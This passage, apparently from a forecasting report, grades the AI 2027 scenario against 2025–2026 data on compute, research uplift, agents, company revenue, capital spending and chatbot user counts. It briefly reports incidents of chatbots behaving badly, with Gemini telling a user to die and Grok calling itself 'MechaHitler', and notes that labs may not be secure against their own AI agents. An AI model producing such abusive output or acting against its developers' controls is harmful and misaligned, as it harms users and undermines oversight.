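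The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. AI Futures Project combined the results within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Most of the difference comes from compute, which was mostly on pace and accounts for seven of the 15 predictions, so a simple average gives it nearly half the weight. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged 53%. AI Futures Project sensibly prefers the category average, the lowest of these figures, because it is less uncertain about the amount of compute than about the capability that compute produces.

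"Mostly on pace" is a generous description of one of the compute predictions. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A year after the scenario's date for finishing that run, the largest known real run, GPT-6 Astra's, is less than a quarter of that size. An undisclosed run could be larger, but this prediction was probably much too fast.

The SWE-bench Verified prediction shows how easily a review can overstate a forecast's accuracy. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review from that autumn, concluded that reality was about a month behind and that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. A reader replied that a month's delay on a four-month forecast is a slowdown of 20% to 25%, and that SWE-bench scores were still a few points short. The reader expected them to reach the predicted level around October, but the best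 score at the end of December was still 80.9%. A prediction for about four months ahead had not come true after nine, which puts its multiplier below 0.45.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The lowest grade went to uplift in AI software research, which is how much AI speeds up the discovery of better methods. This quantity matters most to the story because AI 2027 reaches superintelligence by having AI improve itself. An uplift of 1.9 means that better methods arrive 1.9 times as fast as they would without AI's help. Coding uplift, which measures only how much faster programmers work, is normally higher because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

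Much of the low grade comes from a revised baseline. Suppose a scenario predicts that uplift will rise from 1.2 to 1.4 in nine months, but its forecasters later decide that it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Uplift grew by the predicted 0.2 but only reached the scenario's starting point, so the pace multiplier is zero. Something close to this happened to AI 2027. After the scenario was published, METR released a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, and that the grade was therefore "arguably" too harsh.

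The reply is right about the speed of change, but the error remains. The scenario's dates depend on the level of uplift as well as how fast it grows, and anyone who planned around them would have been early. Still, 0.17 doesn't mean that AI's usefulness to researchers barely increased during 2025.

The evidence on uplift was also poor. At the time of the grading, Anthropic's technical staff had reported a median coding uplift of 2x, while METR's trial had found a slowdown. A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic survey in April 2026 found an average of 4x, but the staff were judging their own productivity and may have been especially enthusiastic.

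### Predictions about agents, rivals and governments

Most of the scenario's descriptions of agents in 2025 held up. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July and showed it booking a trip, much like the scenario's imagined advertisement for ordering a burrito. As predicted, such assistants struggled to find regular users. Specialized coding agents did far better. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The scenario's authors judged that agents were unreliable in practice, as they had predicted, although coding agents may have been slightly better than they had expected.

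AI 2027 was less accurate about how people would use agents and about the race between companies. Programmers gave agents more independence, but not especially often through Slack and Teams, the office chat programs the scenario had described. AI helped a lot with coding and much less with the rest of AI research. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the story, whereas AI Futures Project put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader added that the public seemed to get the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff, and the authors agreed. The story had suggested a much longer delay.

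The scenario also predicted no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors call this only a potential counterexample because users had provoked some of the behavior, and the prediction excluded behavior that users deliberately provoke.

For 2026, the authors consider "Coding Automation" very accurate and "China Wakes Up" mostly wrong. By August, they had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. The scenario has Chinese models about six months behind, close to the roughly seven months implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security is good enough to stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. The authors doubt that Anthropic's or OpenAI's security is that good, since neither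 company is yet secure against its own AI agents.

Some claims were impossible to grade. A reader of the forum copy of AI Futures Project's grading objected that nobody can check whether a model is "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong. Other claims described things that were already true. AI Futures Project admits that its account of how companies train models to follow written rules "was an easy one".

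### The August regrading and the authors' own forecasts

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, and used about 75% for its projections. The business measures had improved. Some months earlier, Lifland had written that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than in February, and that valuations were about on schedule for the $1 trillion the scenario gives for April 2026. The speed-up of research was still well behind the other measures. The largest error was in public salience, a survey measure of how much attention people pay to AI, which had not risen. The AI Digest respondents had made a similar mistake about public concern in 2025.

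The increase from 65% to 75% may partly reflect a change in what AI Futures Project graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. These changes are reasonable, but they mean the two grades don't measure quite the same thing.

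The authors changed their own forecasts by much more. The table gives their median forecasts for an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

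Kokotajlo and Lifland had become more cautious during 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they reversed direction mainly because coding agents improved faster than expected. Both had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

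In August they added a method that extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, V the uplift of an automated coder and d the doubling time in months, the waiting time is

d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates of U = 2, V = 20 and d = 5 give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift (U), which nobody knows well. Using 1.2, the top of METR's range, moves the date to about May 2029, and using the 4 from Anthropic's survey moves it to about September 2027. The forecasters were encouraged that their three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously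 biased toward their existing views.

### Ahead of schedule in November

The assessment changed again in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8. They calculate that this level arrived after 19 months, five months earlier than in AI 2027, for a pace multiplier of about 1.26. Research speed-up had scored 0.17 in February.

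This is plausible but far from certain. On Cotra's assumption that better methods normally supply half to two-thirds of all progress, methods would have to improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast to raise the overall pace to 1.7 times its normal rate. That is faster than the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026. But the low end of METR's range for the total acceleration was 1.3. If AI again accounts for 80% of the acceleration, methods are improving only 1.35 to 1.47 times as fast, and the scenario is still ahead of reality. The estimate also covers only one company.

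Lifland and colleagues say the result surprised them. Even the most aggressive version of their model, using Kokotajlo's August inputs, had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November below 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Such a system could replace a company's entire research staff, so it is a harder milestone than an automated coder, which Kokotajlo had predicted at the start of the year for late 2029. Most of their simple extrapolations point to the second half of 2027, and one points to mid-2028. They describe their analysis of what their model got wrong as highly preliminary.

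Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and argues that they should have done much of the revising months earlier, when the companies were already describing their internal progress.

The authors' forecasts have also been harder to score since August because they now describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or the companies slow development and no such researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

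### Can the grades be trusted?

Self-grading is a weakness, although the authors publish a spreadsheet of every quantitative verdict. Outside checks have produced similar numbers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an assessment by MIT Technology Review, reports that the consultant Johannes Haus divided the scenario into 66 testable claims and until recently put the pace at about 70%. MIT Technology Review found the scenario largely correct on leading companies' revenue, data center spending, power use, coding and hacking, but found that the social, economic and regulatory predictions had missed badly. A single pace multiplier doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone using the scenario to forecast AI's effects on ordinary life.

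The fifteen predictions are also not independent tests, because revenue and valuation tend to rise together, and a company that buys more chips than expected affects several compute predictions at once. The agreement between Haus's 70% and the authors' 75% has the same limitation, because both compare one scenario with one course of events.

The early predictions were arguably easy, because for 2025 and most of 2026 the scenario mainly continues existing trends. Someone who expected no takeover of research by AI could have written much the same account of those years. Its authors wrote in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be difficult to tell whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. But Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, and that company leaders were almost the only group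 to expect faster progress. AI 2027 also expected faster progress than occurred, but its error was modest.

Naam raises a more serious problem. AI may be keeping pace with the scenario in tests but falling far behind it in real work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task length is 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. The true gap is probably smaller, since some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Even a tenfold gap would take more than a year to close if task length doubled every four months.

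## Revenue and capital spending of AI companies

Naam's comparison suggests that AI does much better in tests than in companies' everyday work. Revenue is a useful check on this, because customers who get nothing from a model usually stop paying for it. Revenue reached nearly twice the median forecast in the AI Digest survey for 2025, even though the respondents probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else. Epoch AI found this the most striking result of the survey.

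### What revenue measures

Revenue equals the amount of use multiplied by its price, so it misrepresents use when prices change. Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company reported that lower prices and discounts had cost it about $600 million over the same period. Without them, revenue would have grown 52%.

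Low prices can also inflate use, because a service sold below cost will attract some customers who would leave if they had to pay the full cost. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Its revenue was probably no more than $12.5 billion, so it spent over two dollars for every dollar it earned. This doesn't prove that OpenAI sells below cost, since much of its spending pays for research and training future models.

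Most forecasts concern annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than it actually earned during the year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of g over a year, the year's total is

(1 − 1/g) / ln g

times the annualized figure at the end. For g = 4.75, roughly the growth of 2025, the total is only 51% of the annualized figure. Ajeya Cotra reports on Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earned about $17 billion in 2025, while their annualized revenue in December was about $30.5 billion. A forecaster who confused the two could be wrong by a factor of 1.8 and still have understood the business perfectly.

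Companies also calculate annualized revenue differently. Some extrapolate from a whole quarter's revenue and others from a single day's, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI adds its subscription income to projected customer usage of its products, Landymore reports. Anthropic's figures look sound by comparison. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $81 billion on October 31, $10 billion more than a month earlier. That implies $71 billion at the end of September, close to four times its third-quarter revenue, which is $68 billion.

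A difference in accounting caused a much larger discrepancy that autumn. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion. If a customer pays $100 for an Anthropic model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. On certain such sales, OpenAI records only its own share. Both methods follow accepted accounting rules, and the $70 billion figure was meant to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method. Comparing it with OpenAI's earlier figures would have overstated the company's growth by a factor of 1.4.

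AI companies also sell to one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic pays the rent with money from its own customers and xAI counts the rent as revenue, the two companies' combined revenue includes the same money twice. At the full $15 billion, the double-counted amount would equal about half the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025.

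### Forecasts for 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualized revenue of these three companies in December 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast.

Part of the error came from the starting figure. AI Digest told respondents that the companies' annualized revenue was $4.7 billion, but this used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median respondent therefore expected revenue to grow by a factor of 16 / 4.7 = 3.40, whereas it actually grew by a factor of 30.4 / 6.4 = 4.75. The error splits into

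(6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.40) = 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.90.

The outdated figure and the underestimated growth contributed almost equally to the error. With the correct starting figure and the same growth rate, the median forecast would have been about $21.8 billion.

Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for the year, but this probably explains little. Of the 33 who gave reasons, nine referred explicitly to annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year. Anyone who multiplied the figure AI Digest supplied would also have reached the same forecast under either reading. Many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

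Most of the unexpected growth came from Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.6-fold, to around $20 billion, close to the 3.4-fold growth the median respondent expected for the group. Anthropic's grew tenfold, to about $9 billion; at 3.4-fold growth, it would have reached only $3.1 billion. The difference accounts for about $6 billion of the $8.6 billion in unexpected growth that remains after correcting the starting figure, with OpenAI and xAI contributing a little over $1 billion each. When one part of a total grows much faster than the rest, extending the total's past growth rate gives too low a forecast, because the fast-growing part makes up more of the total every year.

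| Forecast for December 2025 | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, no change from the true level | 6.4 | 30.4 | 4.75 |
| Three companies, AI Digest median | 16 | 30.4 | 1.90 |
| Three companies, Cotra | about 17 | 30.4 | 1.8 |
| Leading company, AI 2027 | 18 | about 20 | 1.1 |

Cotra did only slightly better than the median. She had misread the question as asking about total revenue, but concluded that this made no difference because she had just multiplied the figure provided. Her benchmark forecasts had mostly been too high, so her results were the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

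AI 2027's forecast of $18 billion was the most accurate, but it was easier to make. It came several months after the survey and covered only the leading company, which turned out to be OpenAI. OpenAI's growth surprised forecasters much less than Anthropic's.

### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra's median forecast for the same three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as about fivefold growth, which was also her best guess for the previous year's growth. But $110 billion is 3.6 times the December 2025 figure, and fivefold growth would have given just over $150 billion.

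By early December, the latest figures for Anthropic and OpenAI added up to about $131 billion, excluding xAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes Anthropic's figure from its securities filing. Forlini reports that OpenAI's figure, $50 billion for the end of November, comes from anonymous sources quoted in the *Wall Street Journal*. The table compares these figures with several forecasts, including simple trend forecasts that repeat 2025's growth.

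| Forecast for December 2026 | Forecast ($ billion) | Latest figure ($ billion) | Error factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, no change | 30.4 | at least 131 | 4.3 |
| Three companies, Cotra | 110 | at least 131 | 1.2 |
| Three companies, trend (4.75-fold) | 144 | at least 131 | 0.91 |
| Leading company, AI 2027 | 55 | 81 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, trend (tenfold) | 90 | 81 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI, trend (3.6-fold) | 73 | 50 | 0.69 |

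The trend forecast for the group has been close so far. It implied about $127 billion by early December, slightly below the sum of the latest figures. Anthropic's figure is a month older than OpenAI's, and if Anthropic added another $10 billion in November, the total was already $141 billion. Repeating the previous year's growth would have been more accurate than Cotra's median, although her forecast was much closer than the year before.

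The trend held even though the two companies differed greatly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. AI Futures Project observed at the time that the company was still growing tenfold a year, though one might have expected growth to slow at that size. At that rate, its annualized revenue would have reached about $61 billion by the end of October, and the actual figure was a third higher.

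Extrapolating from Anthropic's first-quarter growth alone would have produced a forecast that was much too high. Epoch AI calculated that tripling every quarter would increase the company's revenue about 80-fold in a year, from $9 billion to $720 billion, and called this pace almost certainly unsustainable. The pace did not hold, as quarterly revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The longer record gave the better forecast for revenue, unlike for time horizons, where the shorter record did better.

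OpenAI's revenue run rate rose quickly until the autumn and then leveled off. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put it at more than $40 billion in August, roughly double the figure at the end of 2025. It reached about $50 billion by the end of September and was still at that level two months later. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources attributed the stall at least partly to customers' poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

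The stall also surprised OpenAI. Forlini reports that November's figure was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a target of around $62 billion. OpenAI missed this target even though it covered the current quarter and the company knew its own sales, prices and release dates. It also expected to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026, more than it had planned.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a better forecast in December 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was more than twice Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic passing OpenAI in revenue within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was well ahead when each company's revenue was counted by its own method. When Anthropic's method was applied to both, the two were almost level at the end of September, with $71 billion at Anthropic and nearly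 $70 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic then added $10 billion in October while OpenAI's revenue stayed flat, so the forecast came true on both comparisons.

AI 2027 has the leading company reach $55 billion in revenue in 2026. OpenAI, which led when the scenario was written, is slightly below that figure, while Anthropic is almost 50% above it. The scenario also gives the leader a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by December 4 its shares were trading 45% higher, which values the company at about $2.2 trillion.

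### Capital spending and next year's capacity

Developers can only sell as much AI as they have chips to run it on. They rent most of those chips from large cloud companies, so those companies' capital spending on data centers affects how much AI people can use a year or two later.

Capital spending has grown much more steadily than revenue. Epoch AI reports that it grew about 70% in 2025, in line with the recent trend, and that the companies planned similar growth for 2026. At that rate, a one-year forecast of no change would be too low by a factor of 1.7, while a forecast that extended the trend would be nearly exact. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

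Large purchases are easier to forecast than revenue because companies have to arrange them in advance. A cloud company can cancel some of the data centers it plans to open next year, but it can't suddenly double their number. A software developer can gain or lose a large number of customers within weeks of a model's release.

To get from spending to computing power, a forecaster has to allow for better chips. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. If spending grows 1.7-fold, companies can buy

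1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's own range is two to three times, and the amount of computing power added in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. The simple calculation was therefore somewhat too low.

AI chips also take time to install after they are bought. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. If installation takes six months, only 12 million of these were working by then, and if it takes three months, 16 million were, which is a third more computing power for the same spending. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months, and by the end of the year this had fallen to weeks.

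OpenAI's revenue has closely followed its data center capacity. At the end of 2024, the company had 0.6 gigawatts and annualized revenue of $5.5 billion, or about $9 billion per gigawatt. A year later, it had 1.9 gigawatts and annualized revenue of about $20 billion, or $10.5 billion per gigawatt. In the spring of 2026, outside analysts expected it to have five to six gigawatts by the end of the year. At $10.5 billion per gigawatt, annualized revenue would be $53 billion to $63 billion. This range is just above the actual $50 billion and includes the target that OpenAI missed.

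The same method fails for Anthropic. An internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about $6.4 billion in revenue per gigawatt. Analysts expected Anthropic also to have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, which at the same rate would bring in $32 billion to $39 billion. By October, its annualized revenue was already more than twice that. The memo is a rival's estimate, and Anthropic's accounting raises its revenue somewhat, but neither is likely to explain the whole gap. Capacity limits how much a developer can sell, but a developer can earn much more from each chip if customers value its models more highly or if it uses fewer chips for research.

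Anthropic's results also show that a company's costs can rise when demand exceeds the capacity it has ordered. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term commitments, which Nolan reports costs significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts this spending at $5 billion. The loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit, though probably a much smaller one than if it had secured the computing power earlier.

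A developer that underestimates how much computing capacity it will need can face high costs, because it can't build a data center in time and has to compete for rented capacity. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If the forecast is too high, the developer pays for chips it doesn't need.

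### Commitments, circular financing and demand

The main worry about current growth is that companies have promised to spend money they haven't yet earned. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in November, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. That is roughly $108 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors in its filing that its growth may slow sharply.

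The cloud companies have taken on risk too. According to Epoch AI, capital spending now takes up most of the largest ones' operating profits, which leaves less to absorb losses if AI sells worse than they expect. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is about an eighth of the roughly $1 trillion a year going into AI chips and data centers. That comparison is a little unfair because the cloud companies also use these chips for other customers and for their own products, such as ad selection.

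A supplier that invests in a customer can also get that money back as revenue. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, as Ehsan notes, and they are also its main suppliers of computing power. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales and the developer can show investors more computing power, but no outside customer has paid for any AI. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses its investment and a customer.

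Investors seemed to share this concern when news of OpenAI's stalled revenue came out on December 4. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% that day and Nvidia's fell 8%, although a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before also weighed on the market. OpenAI was already having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount it sought and its target valuation.

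*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the idea that AI companies are consuming investors' money at an alarming rate. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of its reported losses are an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. When the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. An accounting charge made up $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

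Anthropic's second-quarter profit is good evidence against the claim that the company has been losing enormous sums, but weaker evidence about its future. As Mills points out, Anthropic made that profit largely before it signed computing deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether it can pay for them depends on continued growth.

The growth Anthropic needs is modest by recent standards. Its revenue would have to rise by a third to match its average yearly commitments through 2030, and by more to cover staff and other expenses. Revenue rose 14% in October alone, up from about 11% a month between May and September. Mowshowitz had predicted this recovery in growth a few days before the end of October. The number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year had grown to 11,900, so its sales don't depend on just a few large buyers, though a small group could still account for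 much of the revenue.

OpenAI is in a weaker position, but it is unlikely to run out of money within a year. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending. The more immediate danger is that investors become reluctant to finance further expansion, which would reduce the capacity available in 2028 more than in 2027.

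One company's trouble doesn't necessarily mean that people are using less AI. When xAI had more computing power than it needed, Anthropic rented it. If OpenAI's customers move to Anthropic or Google, those companies will need more chips, and data centers meant for OpenAI could supply them. Data center owners would be in much greater danger if demand fell across the industry, because no other developer would then want the empty space.

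## Users: how many people generative AI reaches

AI companies can pay for their data centers only if demand holds up, and the sign of demand they cite most often is their number of users. This number is easy to misread because someone who works with a chatbot all day and someone who scrolls past an AI-written summary while looking for a phone number each count as one user.

### Choosing AI, relying on it and merely seeing it

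People who open ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app have chosen to use generative AI, but they need not use it often to count as users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who sent a message in the previous seven days as active. Far fewer people use a chatbot every day or depend on one at work.

A larger group sees AI output without asking for it. Google's AI Overviews place a machine-written summary on the search page, and CNBC (2025) reported that they had about two billion monthly users in more than 200 countries. The Gemini app, which people have to choose to open, had just over 450 million at the time. Google can add millions of people to the AI Overviews count by switching the feature on in another country, so a forecast of that count depends mostly on the company's plans.

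It is becoming harder to distinguish people who choose to use generative AI from people who are merely exposed to it. Google's AI Mode, a version of search that works more like a chatbot, had passed one billion monthly users by July 2026, according to The Decoder (2026). Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience". By November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, concluded that both were merging with ordinary search into a single product. Someone who reads a summary they didn't request and then asks it a follow-up question moves from exposure to choice in a single visit. If Google stops reporting the features separately, nobody outside the company will be able to check a forecast of either.

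### The companies' counts

Most of the ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's announcements. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records the figures given by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive: 100 million weekly users for 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025. *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (Willison, 2024) gives the August 2024 figure, and *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (TNW, 2026) gives several of the later ones. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists the Gemini figures since October 2025 by quarter.

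| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users (millions) | Gemini app, monthly users (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | |
| August 2024 | over 200 | |
| February 2025 | 400 | |
| July and August 2025 | 700 | 450 |
| October 2025 | over 800 | 650 |
| February 2026 | 900 | 750 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000 | 950 |
| September and October 2026 | 1,200 | over 1,000 |

The two columns end at similar values, but one counts weekly users and the other counts monthly users. Suppose 50 people use an app every day and another 50 use it once a month. The app has 100 monthly users but only about 62 in a typical week. Gemini, with a billion monthly users, could therefore have far fewer weekly users, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives no weekly or daily figure. Adding the columns would also count many people twice, since many use both products.

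Even counts for a single product can be hard to reconcile. TNW reports that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June 2026, about a month before it approached a billion weekly users. Everyone who is active in a week is also active in that month, so the monthly count should have been clearly higher all along. The two figures probably come from different methods. OpenAI announced on July 31 that it had "more than one billion active users", but the statement quoted by CTV News did not specify a period.

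Reports disagree about what OpenAI's latest user figure covers. At its developer conference in September 2026, OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) attributes them to the company as a whole, while 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) attributes them to ChatGPT alone. The difference may be small. The second article gives just over 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming. Even if none of those people used ordinary ChatGPT, they would make up only 3% of the total.

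ChatGPT took about five months to go from 900 million weekly users to nearly a billion, but the count then apparently rose by another 200 million in two months. Growth may have sped up, or OpenAI may have changed what it counts. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports only "more than 1 billion" weekly users for ChatGPT by itself, which is consistent with either explanation.

### A trend forecast that was twice too high

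ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold between November 2023 and October 2025, to 800 million, or about threefold a year. Extending that rate gives a forecast of 2.4 billion for October 2026. The actual number was 1.2 billion, half the forecast (an error factor of 0.5). A forecast of no change would have been closer, with an error factor of 1.5.

A forecast based only on recent growth would have been worse. In August 2025 CNBC reported that ChatGPT's users had quadrupled in a year, after growing 2.5-fold the year before. Anyone who expected another quadrupling would have forecast 2.8 billion users for August 2026, but the actual figure was a little over one billion.

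The year before, the trend forecast had instead been too low. CNBC's growth rates imply about 70 million users in August 2023 and 175 million in August 2024, a 2.5-fold rise. Another 2.5-fold rise would have given roughly 440 million in August 2025, but the actual figure was 700 million, 1.6 times the forecast. Adding the previous year's gain of 105 million would have given a forecast of 280 million, too low by a factor of 2.5.

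For 2026, adding the recent annual gain in users gave a much better forecast than multiplying by the recent growth rate. ChatGPT gained about 600 million users in the 13 months to October 2025, or about 540 million a year. Adding another 540 million gives about 1.3 billion, which is within about 10% of the actual number. It is hard to know in advance when to switch from one method to the other.

### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

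The number of people who adopt a new product usually follows an S-curve, as scores on a hard benchmark do. Growth slows near the top because few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K),

where N is the number of users, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. When N is tiny, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. At half the ceiling the growth rate has fallen by half, and there the curve is nearly a straight line, which is why adding a constant number of users can work well for a while.

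Like the odds used earlier to extend benchmark scores, N / (K − N) grows by a constant factor each year, where N is the number of users and K is the ceiling on that number. Unlike a benchmark's ceiling, which is roughly known, K is unknown for ChatGPT. It should be below the number of people online, around six billion, and could be far lower.

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a somewhat richer model in 1969. He assumed that people adopt a product for one of two reasons: they hear of it from advertising or the news, or they copy others who already have it. In his equation,

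dN/dt = (p + q N/K) (K − N),

p is the strength of the outside influence and q the strength of imitation. Take a town with 1,000 possible customers, p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 a year. At first people adopt at a rate of 20 a year, all of them because of advertising. Once 500 have the product, the rate is 0.22 × 500, or 110 a year. Once 900 have it, imitation is almost twice as strong, but only 100 people are left to persuade and the rate drops to 38.

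Both equations require a value for the ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data. At 100 million users, the bracket in the logistic equation is 0.93 if the ceiling is 1.5 billion and 0.99 if it is 8 billion, a difference too small to detect in figures that a company rounds to the nearest hundred million. At 800 million users, the bracket is 0.47 for the lower ceiling and 0.90 for the higher one, but by then most of the growth may be over.

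ChatGPT is a good illustration. Each curve in the table passes through 100 million users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

| Assumed ceiling | August 2024, according to the curve | October 2026, according to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 280 million | 1.24 billion |
| 3 billion | 260 million | 1.66 billion |
| 8 billion | 250 million | 2.05 billion |
| None | 240 million | 2.37 billion |
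| Reported | over 200 million | 1.2 billion |

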